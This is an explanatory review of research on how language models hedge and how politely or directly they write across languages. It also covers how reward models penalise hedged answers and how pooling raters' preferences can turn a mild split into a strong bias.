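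With first-person hedges, people agreed with the AI less often (74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8%, up from 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges undid most of the harm from a system that was wrong half the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People who saw first-person hedges still did better overall, perhaps because the hedges made them more careful in general. They searched the internet on 34% of the questions with a hedged reply and 23% of the others. A hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was wrong on half the questions. If the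 AI were right 95% of the time, hedges placed at random would probably lower overall accuracy.

Most of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question. Some thought instead that it was, for example, protecting its credibility, avoiding legal responsibility or trying to seem human. These people may have understood the words correctly, but they did not take the hedge as information about the answer, so they had less reason to check it. Such readers might be more common in another country. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other languages and cultures.

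The difference between "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" may be especially hard to carry over into other languages. Chinese authors often avoid "I" in academic English, and the Japanese *to omou* ("I think") expresses the speaker's own view without a pronoun. A developer who concluded from this experiment that every model should say "I'm not sure" would have to work out what counts as a first-person hedge in each language, then test whether it has the same effect.

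Even readers who respond sensibly to hedges depend on the model to put them in the right places. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. With the models' usual explanations, participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

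The researchers then had the models write each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the stated level of confidence. They also rose when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long hedged answer may therefore reassure readers more than intended.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that chooses its wording according to its internal confidence. They kept only the estimates that people had made when the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used such a model for a whole session, so we don't know whether people would come to trust its hedges more with practice or stop noticing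 them.

This method depends on the model's internal confidence, which is less reliable in most languages other than English. Hedges based on LLaMA3's confidence scores would be placed fairly well in English and poorly in Yoruba, even if readers of both languages understood "I am not sure" the same way. A Yoruba speaker in Nigeria could then find the hedges useless for reasons unrelated to culture.

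### Whether models and people mean the same by "likely"

When a model hedges with "likely" or "probable", its usage should match what readers take those words to mean. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked several models to put a percentage on each of 17 probability phrases. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, and prompted ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, only in Chinese. For comparison, they used an earlier survey of 123 people about the English phrases.

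In English, GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases and GPT-3.5 on 11. They agreed about "almost certain" and "about even", but GPT-4's typical figure for "likely" was 15 points away from people's. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account of the published version from the researchers' institute, gives the number of mismatched phrases as 13. Ballon reports that people took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 put it closer to four-fifths.

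If a user tells GPT-4 that rain is "likely" and asks for a percentage, the model may overstate the chance. But if GPT-4 uses "likely" for claims that are 80% certain, readers will take them as less certain than they are. GPT-4 may not use the word that way, though, because a model, like a person, may define "likely" one way and use it another.

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made little difference to most of the GPT models' figures. Their answers for "highly likely" changed by ten points, and those for "very good chance" by ten to 15. Their answers for "we doubt" changed most, by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation may explain this, because the common Chinese verb *huáiyí* can mean either "doubt" or "suspect". If the prompt used it, the models could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean that something was probably true.

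Tang and colleagues compared the Chinese answers only with English speakers' readings, so their results don't show which model best matches Chinese readers' understanding. ERNIE-4 differed significantly from the survey on 12 phrases, but a model that perfectly reflected Chinese usage might well differ too. Similar answers in both languages are not necessarily a good sign. The students in Jinan took *kěnéng* to mean 50%, well below the British figure for "likely", so a model that gave both words the same number would mislead one group or the other. A survey of Chinese speakers using the same Chinese phrases would show which models come closest to their usage.

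Newer models still have trouble with probability words in English. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models had to describe each prediction with a phrase from a list, which for likelihood was the climate panel's seven phrases. They generally chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Giving them the probability directly, instead of samples to estimate it from, did not solve the problem.

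"Miscalibrated" has a narrower meaning here than usual. A model lost points if it used a stronger phrase for a less likely event or never used some of the phrases. It could use "likely" for 55% and "very likely" for 65% and still score perfectly, as long as it kept the phrases in order and used them all. The test therefore doesn't detect wording that is consistently too strong for its readers.

One remedy is to interpret a phrase by how often the model is right when it uses that phrase, rather than by what people say the phrase means. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the percentages people assign to 115 English phrases and used them to score the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than guessing in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did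 worse than guessing. The researchers then gave each phrase a new value based on the model's own results, which worked better.

A program can use the new accuracy values for each phrase to decide which answers need checking, but readers who see only the words will still read "possibly" in its ordinary sense, even if the model is right 90% of the time when it uses the word. Another language would need its own accuracy values and a separate check of how readers understand the phrases.

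### Hedging on political topics in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) tested hedging in newer models on political rather than factual questions. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were prompted in 16 languages. They wrote passages for and against positions on 14 topics, such as environmental policies (listed under climate change). Another copy of Gemini 3 Flash scored the hedging in each passage from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

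All 11 models hedged more when arguing against a position than for it, by an average of 0.43 points. This was true in all 16 languages, with gaps ranging from 0.18 to 0.71. English and German had some of the largest gaps, while Swahili and Japanese had some of the smallest.

The Japanese passages could be heavily hedged and still show a small gap. If those in favour scored 3.5 and those against scored 3.7, for example, the gap would be only 0.2. The measured gaps therefore neither support nor contradict the finding that GPT-4o hedges most in Japanese. But if the scoring model tends to rate Japanese text as more hedged than English text, measuring the gap within each language largely cancels out that tendency, because it affects the scores on both sides.

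The scoring also counted opposing arguments and general caveats as hedges. A model asked to argue against environmental policies might add a paragraph on their benefits without using words like "perhaps". That kind of hedging has more to do with the model's tendency to avoid one-sided arguments than with its confidence or with tact. Users who asked for a one-sided speech could find the extra paragraph either evasive or fair.

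The average gap varied more between models than between languages. Among models, it ranged from 0.11 points in Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 in Aya Expanse. Gemini 3 Flash was also the scorer, so its low result deserves some caution, but Kimi K2 was nearly as low at 0.16. A user who found a model's political writing too guarded could therefore gain more by switching models than by switching languages.

Amayuelas and colleagues also asked the models to write neutrally, and measured where the neutral passages fell between each model's own arguments for and against. Language affected the results more than the choice of model did, but its effect depended mostly on the topic. No language consistently moved the passages towards one side, and two languages could give different results on democracy but similar ones on renewable energy. If hedging behaves in the same way, the score for each language may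 hide differences between topics, because it is an average over all 14. Japanese, for example, could have a small average gap but a large one on immigration or gender.

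## How polite and direct language models are in different languages

Politeness needs to be tested separately from hedging, because a model can thank the user for a question or apologise for bad news without hedging, and it can hedge every claim and still sound curt. Researchers run two kinds of test. In one, they vary how politely the user writes and check whether the answers improve. In the other, they examine how polite or direct the model's own text is. Both have led to claims about culture, but only the second kind can show whether the model's manner suits its readers.

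### Whether polite prompts get better answers

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, prepared 1,500 prompts, with 100 for each of five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish. They put each one to five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under three conditions: at the start of a conversation, after a polite exchange, and after a rude one. Software scored the 22,500 answers from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, such as coherence, depth and readability, and averaged the eight scores. Averaging the five models' results gives:

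| Tone of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand...?") | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but...") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Plain command ("Explain...") | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know...?") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand...") | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

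The tone of the prompt made a statistically reliable difference only in Spanish, where all five models scored highest when the user was challenging. In the researchers' own test, the gap between challenging and friendly prompts was 0.068, smaller than the 0.086 in the table, but neither gap is likely to be due to chance. In Hindi, deferential prompts scored highest on average, but most of their lead came from Llama 3. In English, the two polite tones scored lowest, though those differences could easily be due to chance. The earlier conversation mattered more in English, where answers scored 0.030 higher after a polite exchange than after a rude one.

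Mehta and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed a Spanish preference for assertive speech. The scores are weak evidence for this, because no Spanish speakers rated the answers. The readability formula and the grammar checker come from work on English, and the formula gives higher scores to short sentences and words with few syllables. If challenging prompts led to shorter sentences, the score would rise whether or not Spanish readers liked the result. These tools may also explain why the Hindi and Spanish scores are lower than the English ones.

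Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier suggested, in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, that each language has its own best level of courtesy. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, had native speakers rank them, and used them to introduce thousands of exam questions. Unlike the software scores for Spanish, exam results show whether the answers are right.

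GPT-3.5's results fit well with the idea that the best level of politeness depends on the language. It did best with the most polite prompt in English, a mid-level one in Chinese, and the second-rudest in Japanese. But GPT-4 did best at the fourth politeness level in all three languages. Its scores varied across levels by only 0.9 points in Chinese and 2.4 in Japanese. They varied by 5.2 points in English, but the best and worst scores came from neighbouring levels, 79.1 at the fourth and 73.9 at the third. If politeness really improved its performance, the scores would probably change more smoothly from level to level.

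Extreme rudeness had a clearer effect, at least on some models. Llama 2's English score fell from 51.3 at the second-rudest level to 28.4 at the rudest. Yin and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 2 that Meta had not yet trained on example answers and human feedback. Its score fell only from 54.1 to 51.2, so most of the sensitivity came from the later training. The trained model may have refused to answer some of the rudest prompts, as it often did in another of their tests.

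The level of politeness in prompts that worked best depended on both the model and the language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the link between tone and quality does not appear stable across model generations. Even a stable link would only help users word their prompts, since a Japanese user could get more correct answers by being blunt and still want polite replies.

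### How models soften their own text

In English, models tend to be cautiously polite. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) compared what people and models write in the same situations. The larger models reproduced many human patterns, and human judges liked their open-ended replies. But the models relied too much on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred to be warm and build rapport. An English-speaking user could therefore find a model overcautious even when cultural differences play no part.

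Models do not soften everything. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful requests each and found that most refusals were explicit and often told users that their request was wrong. None of the 77 refusals checked by hand contained a hedge. People, by contrast, often soften their refusals. Developers may have good reason to want a clear "no" to a dangerous request, but a test based on refusals would make these models look far more direct than a test based on advice.

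A fair comparison between languages therefore has to keep the task the same. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, did this with nine workplace situations, asking three models to write an email to a boss about each one, once from an English prompt and once from a Japanese prompt. They translated the Japanese emails into English and counted what they call high-context markers. These include apologies, thanks, polite request forms and indirect wording. The averages per 100 words were:

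| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |
| Average | 7.75 | 10.48 |

All three models used more markers in Japanese, so they already adjust their manner to the language without being told to. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. Claude used more markers in English than GPT-5.5 did in Japanese. But each figure comes from only nine emails, and counting markers can't show whether a Japanese or American employee would find the amount right.

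### What employees did with the drafts

Sakai and colleagues studied how people respond to such drafts by analysing emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. The situations were a late request for three days' leave to attend a wedding, an objection to a change in how a project collected data, and a refusal to take on a new client proposal. Participants wrote their first email without help. For the other two, they could edit a draft, one with few high-context markers (the low-context draft) and one with many (the high-context draft). The researchers rotated the situations and varied the order of the drafts.

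Without help, the Japanese employees used significantly more high-context markers than the Americans. The difference came mainly from apologies, polite request forms, and intensifiers such as "sincerely" before an apology or thanks. The markers also included hedging words and verbs such as "might", but these were not a main source of the difference. The result therefore supports the view that Japanese employees soften requests to a boss more than Americans do, but gives little reason to think that they express more doubt.

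In the drafts for the leave request, the high-context version apologises five times and calls the request selfish, while the low-context version doesn't apologise. Both include the sentence "I am writing to request three days of leave", and neither expresses doubt about the wedding or the dates. Learning to write the high-context version for Japanese users would not teach a model to say "perhaps" more often when answering a question about geography.

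Both drafts pulled people's emails towards their own style. Compared with the emails that participants had written alone, the number of markers per 100 words changed as follows:

| Participants | With the low-context draft | With the high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group moved much further when the draft clashed with its usual style. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they don't fit the writer's culture. But this pattern would appear even if everyone treated both drafts the same way, because participants kept most of the draft they received. On average, at least 85% of the words in their final emails came from it.

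Suppose a writer's own emails have 10 markers per 100 words, and 90% of the final email comes from the draft. If the rest keeps the writer's own style, then

change = 0.9 × (markers in the draft − 10)

A draft with 6 markers lowers the writer's count by 3.6, and a draft with 10.5 raises it by 0.45. She is equally willing to accept both, but the first is further from her own style, so keeping most of it changes her writing more.

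Another of the researchers' results fits this explanation. For every extra marker in a participant's unaided email, the change after seeing a draft was lower by 0.93. The final emails therefore depended very little on how the writer had started out. (Part of this is ordinary variation, since the unaided email concerned a different situation, and someone who happened to apologise a lot in one email would probably apologise less in the next.)

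The experiment shows that people accept a style they would not have chosen. Japanese participants edited the low-context draft slightly more than the high-context one, with 86.9% of their final words coming from the draft, compared with 90.4%. For Americans the shares were 94.5% and 93.7%, a difference that could be chance. Sakai and colleagues suggest that too little softening in an email is riskier for a Japanese employee than too much is for an American. This is plausible, but how much of a draft people kept is a poor measure of how much they liked it, since editing takes effort and nobody sent these emails.

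Participants also said which draft felt more natural or appropriate, a closer test of whether audiences judge the same wording differently. Among the Japanese participants, 49% chose the high-context draft, 19% chose the low-context one, and 23% found both equally natural. Among the Americans, 30% chose the low-context draft, 22% chose the high-context one, and 40% found both equally natural. The groups leaned in opposite directions, in line with the stereotype, but about half of the Japanese participants did not choose the high-context draft. A developer who always gave Japanese users the high-context version would suit many of them but irritate some.

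Even these differences may be larger than usual. For each situation, the researchers chose the two of six drafts that differed most in their number of markers. They also analysed only people who had asked to see both drafts, which excluded 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to express themselves in their own words, and they might have edited the drafts more heavily.

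### Translating emails from English into Japanese

Translation poses a similar problem, because a model can either keep the writer's manner or replace it with one that suits the reader. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) used three prompts to have GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese. In the first prompt, they asked only for a translation. In the second, they said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitable tone. In the third, they also explained Japanese business etiquette.

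With the simple prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful ending such as *-san*. With the second prompt, it switched to surnames, and with the third, it also used job titles. Words that strengthen an apology or thanks appeared six times in the English emails, seven times in the simple translations, and 12 times with each of the other prompts. Some translations also began a request or objection by apologising for the trouble it would cause, which none of the originals did.

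The translated emails were not clearly less direct than the originals, and they did not express more doubt. Phrases such as "I believe", which present a claim as the writer's own view, appeared three times in the originals and once or twice in each set of translations. Counts this small, from only five emails, are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Sakai's experiment, where Japanese emails differed from American ones mostly in apology and deference.

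Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated how appropriate the translations were on a seven-point scale. The simple prompt averaged 5.52, the one that described the reader 5.72, and the one that explained etiquette 5.83. Both longer prompts did significantly better than the simple one, but the difference between them could have been chance, so describing the reader may achieve much of the improvement. The gain was modest, and even the simple prompt's translations scored well above the middle of the scale.

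Unlike most studies of models' politeness and directness, this one includes ratings by the intended audience. However, Tenzer and colleagues averaged the separate ratings of politeness, directness and formality, which were so closely related that participants seem to have given nearly the same answer to each. The averages show which emails participants found suitable overall, but not whether any seemed too direct.

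One of the translations also shows how added politeness can alter the facts. An employee had asked for two more days to finish a report because a colleague had not yet updated a dashboard. With the etiquette prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The Japanese supervisor may appreciate the humility, but the employee had not blamed the delay on their own carelessness. In a medical or legal answer, such an addition could be more serious than an awkward tone.

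### When a polite answer is still wrong

A model can use polite words and still break the rules of politeness. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied this in *We Politely Insist* using *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual courtesy in which people make offers they expect others to decline. For example, if an Iranian taxi driver says the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying. Replying "That's very kind, thank you" would be polite in English, but in Iran it breaks the rules of *taarof*, and the driver may go unpaid.

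One study used 450 short scenes, and five native speakers reviewed the expected behaviour in each. The speaker should use *taarof* in about 70% of the scenes and reply straightforwardly in the rest. Five models from 2024 read the scenes in English and wrote replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time.

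The models replied suitably 76% to 93% of the time when a straightforward reply was right, but none did so more than 42% of the time when the scene called for *taarof*. On the *taarof* scenes, native Persian speakers replied suitably 81.8% of the time and people of Iranian heritage 60.0%. The models did no better than non-Iranians, who managed 42.3%. Rudeness had little to do with the models' failures. A program that detects politeness classed 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies to *taarof* scenes were what an Iranian would expect.

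When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's success rate on *taarof* rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts hardly affected the larger models. These models could handle *taarof* much better than their English results suggested, but mentioning the country was not enough to bring out that ability. A chatbot may therefore respond in a different manner to an Iranian who writes in English than to one who writes in Persian, even if both were raised with the same expectations.

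*Taarof* is an extreme test because it governs whether to accept an offer, and most questions to a chatbot involve no offer. It also shows why counting polite words is a limited measure of politeness. A chatbot that warmly thanks a taxi driver for offering a free ride would score well, even though under *taarof* the passenger should insist on paying.

### Who judges whether a model is direct

Many comparisons across languages use another model as the judge because finding native speakers of each language is slow and expensive. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, collected advice from eight models on 600 everyday problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. They covered 13 languages, including Korean, German and Arabic. For every language except English, the model either answered in that language and had its answer translated, or answered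 in English as if it were a native speaker of that language. GPT-4o then scored the directness of the advice from 1 to 5.

Pretending to be a native speaker generally made the models' advice more direct and more likely to recommend confronting the other person. In one example, GPT-5.5 helped someone whose boyfriend meets every complaint with "I didn't mean to". Its advice in Korean included the hope that he would not take the feedback as an attack. When it answered in English as a "native Korean speaker", it told him to stop defending himself and take responsibility. Researchers who use this English role-play to study Korean manners could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how models behave in Korean. Won and Hu do not claim that either version is closer to what Koreans would say, since that would require comparing both with answers from Korean speakers.

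The scores also don't reflect the Korean verb endings that mark respect, because GPT-4o saw only English text. Judging the original Korean would not necessarily fix this. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, found that model judges often confused *haeyo*, an everyday polite style, with the more formal *hapsyo*. Their agreement with human judges on the level of respect was 0.69, and rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple program to check the endings. A German translation would need a different check, because German speakers mark distance partly by choosing between *du* and *Sie* for "you".

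Human ratings avoid these mistakes, but they measure directness only if raters score it separately. In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025), people rate replies in Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish for cultural appropriateness, helpfulness and fluency. One task is to help someone write a considerate message to a grandmother they have not visited lately. A low appropriateness rating could mean that the message is too blunt, apologizes clumsily or addresses her in the wrong way, and a developer would need to fix each of these differently.

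## What raters of different backgrounds teach a model about hedging

Reward models learn from raters' choices how to score answers, and researchers have shown that these models penalise hedges in English. It is much harder to tell whose preference the penalty reflects, because the best-known datasets with raters from many countries don't include an analysis of how each country's raters judge hedged answers.

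### The penalty for hedging

In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* provided early evidence by testing a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities, each cut off before the city's name, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The formula that usually links such scores to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that a rater will choose answer A over answer B with probability

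P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict that raters would choose each opening half the time. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that they would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The raters were far less one-sided than the reward model. In the four datasets behind it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also favored plain texts over boosted ones by 9%. The raters' mild aversion to hedges seems to have become a strong one in the reward model, although scores for unfinished replies are a poor guide to scores for whole answers.

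The same researchers compared three versions of GPT-3. The original and the one OpenAI had trained on example answers used more hedges than boosters. The one OpenAI had trained with human feedback used more boosters, so the change appeared at the stage that uses raters' choices.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested the OpenAssistant model along with four newer reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. The test replies were complete, and each gave an answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

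All five models tended to reverse the last two, ranking the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The OpenAssistant model did this 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the set of questions, and three newer Skywork models did it 76% to 99% of the time. The only exception in 20 tests was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ranked the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on one set.

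The penalty often outweighed correctness. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models were on average 22.6 percentage points less accurate at scoring it above an unhedged wrong answer. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, which was close to guessing even without hedges, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

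The penalty also depended little on whether a reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. On general exam questions, the top-ranked model scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could tell right answers from wrong ones, and 98.6% when it could not. Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by finding the pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers and subtracting it. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the models did not depend on the penalty to judge other qualities.

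### Who the raters are

If mostly American raters taught the models this penalty, it could reflect an American preference. The older data can't show whether it does. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of the four used to train the OpenAssistant model, came from 115 raters, and the public version does not show which rater made each choice, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

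Newer datasets record more about their raters. Zhang and colleagues built one called Community Alignment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes another, for which people talked with 21 models and scored the replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents ratings collected for NVIDIA, and *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents ratings of answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

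| Dataset | Raters | Origin of raters | Language of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Almost all English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | English, plus a part in 13 other languages |
| CARE | 9 main raters | 2 Chinese, 2 Arab, 5 Japanese | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 66% of comparisons not in English |

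None of the four studies breaks down reactions to hedging or tone by country, and each dataset has features that would make this difficult.

PRISM has the widest spread of countries for a single language, but an average of only 20 people per country of birth. Researchers would need about 385 independent raters per country to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two countries, such as 40% and 50% choosing a hedged answer. The participants were also disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues asked them about qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness, but not about how sure an answer sounded. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which leaves little room for caveats.

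In the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, 85% of the raters were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The raters in the multilingual part were more varied, but they judged answers in languages they spoke fluently. If raters of Japanese answers favoured hedges more than raters of English answers did, we could not tell whether the cause was their upbringing or the Japanese phrasing.

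CARE's raters scored each answer from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Additional raters largely agreed with them on a sample of the questions. But two people cannot represent Chinese readers' preferences about hedging, and raters who agree about a wedding custom may still disagree about when an answer should say "perhaps".

Community Alignment is the largest of the four, with 233,319 comparisons. It accompanies a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Both could support a good analysis by country, but the survey was designed to reveal differences in values, such as whether people prefer religious or secular advice to someone who is grieving. Neither includes Japan, China or Germany, and some of linguists' strongest claims about hedging concern those countries.

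### Influences other than culture

Raters also follow instructions. Wang and colleagues told theirs to favour answers that acknowledged uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. "I think it is 50 miles" is two words longer than "It is 50 miles", so a rater who saw no other difference was supposed to choose the plain version. The researchers also told raters to avoid "I think that" when explaining their own ratings.

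The way developers combine ratings can also hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Suppose five raters compare a plain answer with a hedged one, on a scale from 3 (the plain answer is much better) to −3 (the hedged answer is much better), and give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, and records a clear preference for the plain answer. It drops the ratings of the two people who preferred the hedged answer, so the result can't show whether they came from the same country.

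Some preference data come from models rather than people. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 rated the responses in two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. A reward model trained on such data may copy another model's dislike of hedges, which a rater's nationality could not explain.

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by background in how people judge AI answers. They asked 57 employees of one multinational company to compare AI answers with versions that another model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Participants chose the rewritten version 66.8% of the time, and neither location nor first language had a statistically significant effect on this overall preference.

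This is weak evidence that background doesn't matter. The estimated odds of choosing the rewritten answer were 50% lower for speakers of South Asian languages than for native English speakers, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Language and location did have significant effects when the questions were about fairness. The experiment also did not isolate hedging. In one example, the original answer begins with "Absolutely!" and says that readers will "certainly" judge a writer's clothes, while the rewritten answer is milder and less certain. Someone who chose the rewritten answer might have disliked the insult, the boosters or both.

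For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment, so differences in the text could not explain regional differences in the ratings. Raters from China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest. A similar dataset of plain and hedged answers would show whether people in different countries react differently to the same hedge.

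Raters also differed in how often they said they did not understand a comment. The share was about 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. All the comments were in English, so one might expect native speakers to have had less trouble. Some raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to say that they did not understand. That reluctance could also affect how they judge a chatbot that admits it is unsure.

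### Why similar answers cannot reveal a preference

Even a perfectly balanced group of raters cannot reveal a preference about hedging if every answer they see hedges to the same degree. Suppose a rater's liking for an answer is its general quality, q, plus h if it contains a hedge. When both answers are hedged, the difference is

(q₁ + h) − (q₂ + h) = q₁ − q₂

When two answers hedge equally, a rater who loves hedges and one who hates them will make the same choice, because each rater's taste for hedging affects both answers equally. The same is true when neither answer contains a hedge, as is usual with factual questions.

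Zhang and colleagues found that people in each of the five countries they studied varied widely in the values they preferred, but 21 language models gave much more uniform answers. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of these sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first.

They then tried to train models towards particular values, using another model to pick the answer closest to each value. Models trained on the usual answers did little better than chance at expressing the intended values, even when those answers came from 21 different models. When one model instead wrote four deliberately different answers at once, the success rate for the main training methods rose to about 70–90%.

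The same approach could work for hedging, but a request for "diverse values" may not produce answers that differ in how much they hedge. Four answers about the distance to a town can reflect four outlooks on life and all state the distance without hedging. Researchers would have to ask specifically for differences in confidence and keep the answers similar in other ways, because a rater who rejects a rambling hedged answer may dislike only the rambling.

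PRISM has this problem after the first round of each conversation. Participants first saw replies from up to four models, but in later rounds they compared two replies from the model they had rated highest. Those replies were more alike and received closer scores. If a participant's favourite model rarely hedged, most of their later comparisons could not show how they felt about hedging.

### How pooling turns a disagreement into a rule

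Suppose raters do see a fair comparison, between a plain answer and a hedged answer that are otherwise identical. A quarter of them choose the hedged answer 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. The pooled data give a gap of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or −0.41, so the hedged answer scores 0.41 lower for everyone. The minority's ratings alone would give ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or +0.85, and the majority's would give −0.85. The pooled gap therefore understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority.

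A gap of −0.41 looks like a compromise, since it predicts that 40% of choices will go to the hedged answer. But developers train the language model to get high scores, not to reproduce the raters' split. A common method also discourages it from moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number called β sets how strong that restraint is. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by e^(gap ÷ β). A model that originally hedged half the time would end up as follows:

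| β | Hedged answers after training on pooled ratings | Hedged answers after training on the minority's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.98% |

With β at 0.1, a fairly common value, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the model's behaviour. Another common method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If eight answers differ only in whether they hedge, and each is equally likely to hedge or not, a hedged answer is kept only when all eight hedge, which happens on average once in 256 attempts. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a hedged answer can still win by being more accurate or better explained, but the penalties that Fein and colleagues measured suggest it would often have to be much better.

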